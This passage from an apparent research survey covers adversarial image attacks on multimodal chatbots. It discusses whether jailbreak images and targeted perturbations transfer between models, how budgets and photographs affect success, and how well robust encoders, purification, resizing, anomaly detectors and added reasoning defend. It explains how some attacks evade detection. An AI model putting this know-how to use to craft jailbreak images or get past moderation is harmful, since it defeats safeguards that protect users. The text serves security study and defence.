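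The benefit of SPARK's warm start varied much less between judges. On the ImageNet training classes, it raised the success rate by 3.7 points under one judge and 2.9 under the other, and the mean score by 0.029 and 0.028. A difference between two attacks under one judge is therefore more trustworthy than either success rate alone, and a difference in mean scores may be more trustworthy still. Nie and colleagues provide their scoring instructions but don't name the model that used them, so others can't reproduce the scores exactly.

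Agreement between two language models doesn't show that people would agree with either. In the M-Attack tests, Li and colleagues reviewed 20% of the keyword-matching results by hand, but deciding whether keywords match a description is easier than deciding whether two sentences deserve a similarity score of 0.4 or 0.6. A human check of the similarity scores would be most useful near the threshold, where a small disagreement changes the success rate. Raters should also not know which attack produced each description.

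Retests by other teams have given mixed results. The MPCAttack team's average for M-Attack was close to Jia and colleagues' figure, but its average for FOA-Attack was lower than theirs. Nie and colleagues measured an average of 2.1% for AnyAttack on ten commercial models, which supports the low end of the disputed range.

Most of these repeated tests come from teams proposing a rival attack. Even if they act in good faith, these teams have more reason to find the best settings for their own method than for someone else's. Nie and colleagues reduced this risk by using the original implementations of the rival attacks. In a stronger test, a team with no method of its own would run all the attacks and choose any settings on victim models that it leaves out of the final comparison.

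## Where transfer fails and what defences do

The targeted attacks compared so far change what an image seems to show. Image jailbreaks, which aim to make a model answer harmful requests, have transferred far less well.

### Images meant to override refusals

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open multimodal models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). The models combined image encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP with language models from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each jailbreak image had to work with many requests, and the language model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

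Schaeffer and colleagues made images on 30 of the models, one model at a time. Every image worked on the model used to make it, and none worked on any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model made no difference, nor did safety training. They then made each image on a group of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including with requests not used to make it, but failed on every model outside the group.

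In the earlier linear example, going from one surrogate to eight raises the effect on an unseen victim from 0.45 to 0.82. A larger ensemble helps much less if the models share very little. Suppose the part specific to each model is 20 times as long as the shared part, instead of twice as long. Eight surrogates then achieve an effect of $1/\sqrt{1+400/8}\approx0.14$ on an unseen victim, while a white-box attack on that victim achieves about 20. We would expect the ensembles to fail if the ways an image can override refusals were almost entirely different from model to model.

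Schaeffer and colleagues next tested transfer between models that started from the same encoder, language model and connector, where it should be easiest. On versions trained with additional data, the attack raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. The attack was also weaker on a version trained for three passes through the same data instead of one, which scored about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack.

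Attacks optimised against eight closely related models together scored nearly the maximum on most of the other related models. An outsider is unlikely to have eight models closely related to a commercial one, so this result matters more for products built on lightly fine-tuned open models, because the original models are public.

One related model resisted every transfer attack, even those using eight surrogates. Its training differed by including a stage for the connector alone before training the connector and language model together. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong hint that transfer depends on how a model passes visual information to its language model.

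Schaeffer and colleagues are careful not to claim that transferable image jailbreaks don't exist, and say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. Niu and colleagues reported transfer between open models in 2024, though Schaeffer and colleagues point to key differences between the two studies. In 2026, Lin and colleagues presented FORCE, a method for making transferable image jailbreaks. The failures of 2024 therefore show that image jailbreaks are difficult to transfer, but don't rule it out.

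### Shared vision, separate control

Using three open surrogates, O-Attack made ten commercial models describe the wrong scene 77% of the time. But image jailbreaks made using eight models failed on every model outside that group. One explanation is that different models' encoders learn similar visual meanings, while control over the answer depends on each model's connector and language model.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an encoder describes every image with two numbers. The number $a$ measures how much the image looks like a market, and $b$ is close to zero for all ordinary photographs. Two models use $a$ in the same way when they describe a picture, but their willingness to answer a harmful request is

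$$c_1=0.1a+2b,\qquad c_2=0.1a-2b.$$

The two models behave alike on ordinary photographs because $b$ is near zero, so training on such photographs does not push $b$ to affect both models in the same direction. Suppose an attacker changes the vector $(a,b)$ by a length of 1. To produce a description of a market, the attacker raises $a$, which works on both models. To make the first model comply, the attacker puts almost the whole change into $b$. This raises $c_1$ by about 2.0 and lowers $c_2$ by about 2.0, so the attack has the opposite effect on the second model.

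This explanation fits the resistant related model, since that model started with the same encoder and language model as the others. It also fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that jailbreaks transfer when they act directly on the vectors after the connector. And it fits the unsafe images that O-Attack got past content moderation, because the moderating models misidentified the scene and so could approve the images without breaking a rule.

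However, the connector has to preserve some information, because a description of a market also has to pass through it. Although the vectors just after the connector differ between models, Gupta and colleagues found that models with the same language model had very similar vectors again in its last layer. The language model apparently learns to undo its connector's distortions for ordinary pictures. Training does not require it to do this for the unusual vectors that a jailbreak may depend on, which $b$ stands for in the example.

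Transfer can also fail without a separate connector. Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images in very different ways, but they did not test any models of this kind.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that transfer may also fail because an image gives the attacker too much freedom. Their images had 512 by 512 pixels and 256 levels for every colour value, which allows about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ images. A well-known text attack that did transfer chose among only about $10^{100}$ strings. But freedom alone can't explain the failure, because targeted attacks do transfer when the attacker can choose among about $10^{228{,}000}$ images. That is the number allowed by a budget of 16/255 on a smaller image, where each of the 150,528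 values can take up to 33 levels.

The two kinds of attack also differ in ways unrelated to connectors. A jailbreak image has to work with many requests, while a targeted perturbation is usually made for one pair of images. Schaeffer and colleagues also optimised through the whole model, while most targeted attacks use only the encoders. This last difference is probably not decisive, because LAMP, the attack on models that read several images, also took gradients through a language model and still transferred. However, LAMP only had to make the answers wrong. Shared vision is a plausible explanation, but a direct test would have to change only the goal and keep the models, budget and optimisation the same.

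### Smaller budgets

Even attacks on what an image seems to show succeed much less often when the attacker can change the image less. Nie and colleagues ran five attacks at three perturbation budgets and averaged the targeted success rates over six commercial models.

| Attack | 16/255 | 12/255 | 8/255 | Share of success left at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% | 29.7% | 12.2% | 31% |
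| FOA-Attack | 46.2% | 34.3% | 14.7% | 32% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 69.2% | 55.7% | 33.2% | 48% |
| MPCAttack | 69.7% | 60.2% | 34.3% | 49% |
| O-Attack | 81.4% | 67.3% | 47.7% | 59% |

Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 reduced the weaker attacks' success rates by about two thirds and O-Attack's by about two fifths. O-Attack's mean similarity score fell less, from 0.673 to 0.484, so many of its failures at the smaller budget were probably partial matches that scored below the success threshold.

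Reducing the perturbation budget also revealed large differences between the models. At 16/255, O-Attack's success rates on the six models lay between 77% and 86%. At 8/255, they ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. The results for the smaller budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 images per model. The standard error would then be up to five points, which is too small to explain the 34-point gap.

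Shrinking a perturbation made for a large budget works much less well than making one for the smaller budget. Shahgir and colleagues took perturbations that their generator, SPARK, had made for 16/255 and scaled or clipped them to 8/255. At most 5.3% succeeded, compared with 53.4% at full strength. A generator trained for 8/255 reached 22.1%. This is mildly encouraging for defenders, since a filter that removed half of a perturbation might stop far more attacks than the 22.1% result suggests, as long as the attacker had not prepared for the filter.

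### Other models and other photographs

Seed 2.0 was the hardest to fool of the 24 models that Nie and colleagues tested. O-Attack succeeded on 49.2% of images, MPCAttack on 23.4% and M-Attack-V2 on 15.7%. The low rates for all three suggest that the resistance comes from the model rather than from a weakness of one attack. Seed 2.0 may resist partly because it detects both the source and target images. When the source was a camera and the target a street, for example, it described a composite scene.

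Transfer also depends on the photographs. Shahgir and colleagues attacked three recent commercial models using PRAFAttack with five surrogate encoders and SPARK initialisation. The table gives targeted success at 16/255.

| Photographs | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used to train SPARK | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% | 53.2% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% | 51.5% |
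| ObjectNet | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% | 34.3% |

SPARK's average success rate changed little on classes absent from its training data, but fell by more than a third on ObjectNet. The generator is not the main cause of this drop, because the success rate of PRAFAttack with a random start also fell, from 48.8% to 30.2%.

ObjectNet's photographs show everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The surrogates may embed such pictures less clearly, which would give the attack a vaguer target. The victim may also misdescribe the target photograph, which counts against the attack. These results don't separate the two possibilities, but they do mean that ImageNet success rates probably overstate the risk for casual or cluttered photographs.

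### Encoders trained to resist

Most transfer attacks aim at the image encoder, so an obvious defence is to train an encoder that is harder to mislead. TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, applies adversarial training to CLIP. In the form given by *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), it solves

$$\min_{\omega}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{T(t_{y_i})\cdot E_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)}}{\sum_j e^{T(t_j)\cdot E_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)}}.$$

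Here $\omega$ denotes the image encoder's parameters, $t_j$ is a sentence naming class $j$, and $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$. The inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer step adjusts the encoder so that the perturbed image still matches the sentence naming its correct class.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in their work on Robust CLIP, needs no labels or text. It trains the new encoder to give an altered image the embedding that the original encoder, $E_0$, gives the unaltered one:

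$$\min_{\omega}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|E_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)-E_0(x_i)\|^2.$$

Suppose training brings this distance below some number $\eta$ for every allowed perturbation. An unaltered image is the case $\delta_i=0$, so its new embedding lies within $\eta$ of the old one. By the triangle inequality, an attack within the budget can move the new embedding by at most $2\eta$. The same loss therefore limits both the damage from an attack and the change on ordinary images. The second limit lets a developer put a FARE encoder into an existing multimodal model, and *Robustness in Both Domains* describes the drop in ordinary performance as minimal.

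This protection is strongest near the training budget. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a FARE encoder trained at 2/255. On image classification, its accuracy was 70.6% on unaltered images, 44.6% under attack at 2/255 and 18.6% at 4/255. TeCoA's accuracy fell less sharply as the attack grew stronger, and it did better than FARE on ImageNet but worse on other datasets.

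These budgets are much smaller than those of current transfer attacks. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA was trained at 1/255, a sixteenth of the usual 16/255. Robust encoders may still help, because a transfer attack uses its budget less efficiently than a white-box attack. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, the damage is proportional to the budget times the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. If that cosine were 0.125, a transfer attack at 16/255 would do about as much damage as a white-box attack at 2/255, which an encoder trained at 2/255 is meant to resist. The calculation assumes that the loss is nearly linear, which is doubtful for a change as large as 16/255, but it explains why the two budgets are not directly comparable.

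*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examined robust encoders in complete multimodal models under an untargeted transfer attack at 16/255. The attack used several ordinary encoders as surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. The victim models described 100 images of common objects. The paper reports that its approach was effective.

However, the attack was an older one, the combination that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard in 2023, and it did poorly in later targeted tests. An untargeted test is easier for the attacker, but a defence that stops this attack might still fail against O-Attack or PRAFAttack.

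The surrogates were also ordinary encoders, so the attacker had not adapted to the defence. An adapted attacker would include a robust encoder among the surrogates, which should raise the cosine similarity and therefore the damage. If all developers adopted the same public encoder, attackers would have an almost perfect surrogate for part of every model. A useful test would report accuracy on ordinary images and the success rate of a current attack, both with ordinary surrogates alone and with the defended encoder added.

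### Cleaning the image

Other defences leave the encoder unchanged and try to remove the perturbation when an image arrives. Purification moves an altered image, or its embedding, closer to what is typical of unaltered ones. *FPT-Noise* (2025) discusses several defences of this kind for CLIP. CLIPure purifies the embedding before CLIP chooses a label. A defence by Xing and colleagues relies on the observation that an adversarial image's embedding is unusually stable under a little random noise.

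*FPT-Noise* argues that existing defences work poorly or take too much time, and that Xing and colleagues' method needs manual tuning. Its authors were proposing a rival defence, so they had reason to stress these drawbacks. A defence that protects CLIP as a classifier also may not protect a chatbot, because the chatbot's language model receives patch tokens and not just one embedding for the whole image.

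Compression and resizing take less computation, but they mainly remove fine detail. Suppose a service halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels. Averaging typically reduces independent noise of plus or minus 16 at each pixel to about 8, but it doesn't reduce a change of 16 that all four pixels share.

Recent perturbations seem to be closer to the second case. In Nie and colleagues' examples, older attacks produce fragmented, fine-grained patterns, while O-Attack produces contours and whole shapes that resemble objects in the target. Most recent attacks also randomly crop and enlarge the image during optimisation, so the perturbation already has to remain effective under changes similar to resizing. Commercial services probably resize many images already, and the published success rates include the effect of whatever preparation they do. Resizing or light compression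 may still stop some attacks, but is unlikely to be enough alone.

*Forbid Your Attention* (2026) runs a more demanding test. It introduces an attack that changes selected frequencies of an image to draw a model's focus away from the main content. The paper tests the attack on Qwen2-VL, an open multimodal model, against adversarial fine-tuning, frequency filtering, random transformations and a check for consistency between visual tokens. It reports that the attack still outperformed rival attacks by a wide margin under these defences.

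That conclusion is about how the attacks rank. An attack can still outperform the others when a defence lowers the success rates of all of them, so a defender needs the success rates with and without each defence. The paper calls its defences adaptive because they target the kind of change its attack makes. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it.

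### Detecting altered images

A service could also judge each image on its own and refuse to process those that seem altered.

In *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used four standard anomaly detectors to look for altered images among ordinary ones, based on their embeddings. They made the altered images with Illusion Attack, an older method that moves an image's embedding towards that of a target text. They then designed their own attack, PTA, which is also designed to keep the altered image's embedding close to those of ordinary images. The table gives the altered image's average position, as a percentage, when each detector ranked it with 100 reference points from most to least suspicious. An ordinary image would average about 50%.

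| Task and attack | Nearest neighbours | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, Illusion Attack | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Classification, PTA | 35.6% | 21.8% | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Retrieval, Illusion Attack | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Retrieval, PTA | 9.3% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

All four detectors almost always ranked images altered by the older attack as the most suspicious or very near it, so testing against that attack alone would have made them look almost perfect. When the attacker took detection into account, the detectors lost most of this advantage in classification and some of it in retrieval, where the altered images still ranked among the most suspicious tenth on average.

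The older attack was easy to spot because encoders of this kind place images and texts in separate regions of their shared space. An image whose embedding lands among the texts is out of place. Zhang and colleagues work out how far an attacker can go without being conspicuous. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average embedding of texts about the target and that of images about it, and let $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ measure the spread within each group. Suppose the detector accepts an embedding only if its average squared distance from those images is at most $\beta$. The smallest possible average squared distance to the texts is then

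$$\Big(\max\big\{\|\Delta\|-\sqrt{\beta-\sigma_S},\,0\big\}\Big)^2+\sigma_T.$$

The square root is the maximum distance the altered embedding may lie from the centre of the image group. If the gap between the groups is 0.8 and the detector allows a distance of 0.5, the altered embedding is at least 0.3 from the centre of the text group. A stricter limit of 0.2 raises this minimum to 0.6, but the detector will also reject more ordinary images.

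Attacks on chatbots usually aim at a target image, whose embedding already lies among those of other images, so $\Delta$ is close to zero and, by the formula, the attacker faces almost no obstacle. The detectors might therefore do worse against M-Attack or O-Attack than against Illusion Attack. Zhang and colleagues tested classification and retrieval with multimodal encoders, not models that answer in text, so their results don't show whether this happens.

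False alarms also make detectors hard to use in practice. Suppose a service flags the most suspicious 5% of images, and one image in 10,000 is adversarial. Even if the detector catches every attack, it flags about 500 images for each adversarial one. Refusing all of them would inconvenience many users, so the service would need a second, more accurate check.

### More reasoning

Many recent models can reason more before they answer. Nie and colleagues tested whether this protects them, using O-Attack and MPCAttack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. More effort did not consistently lower the attacks' success rate or mean similarity score. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort, and its mean similarity score rose from 0.601 to 0.649.

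Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning can amplify an attack. In one of their examples, the attack fails when GPT-5.5 answers directly and succeeds when the model reasons with high effort. But one example could be an accident, and if this test also used about 100 images, a six-point difference could be due to chance. The evidence that more reasoning is not a reliable defence is stronger than the evidence that it strengthens attacks.

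More reasoning might not help because, in the typical design, it starts only after the encoder has misread the image, so it may only add detail to the wrong description. Reasoning could be more useful if the model also had independent information about the image, such as from a second encoder with different training, or if it were instructed to look for signs of alteration. Varying only the reasoning effort tests neither possibility.
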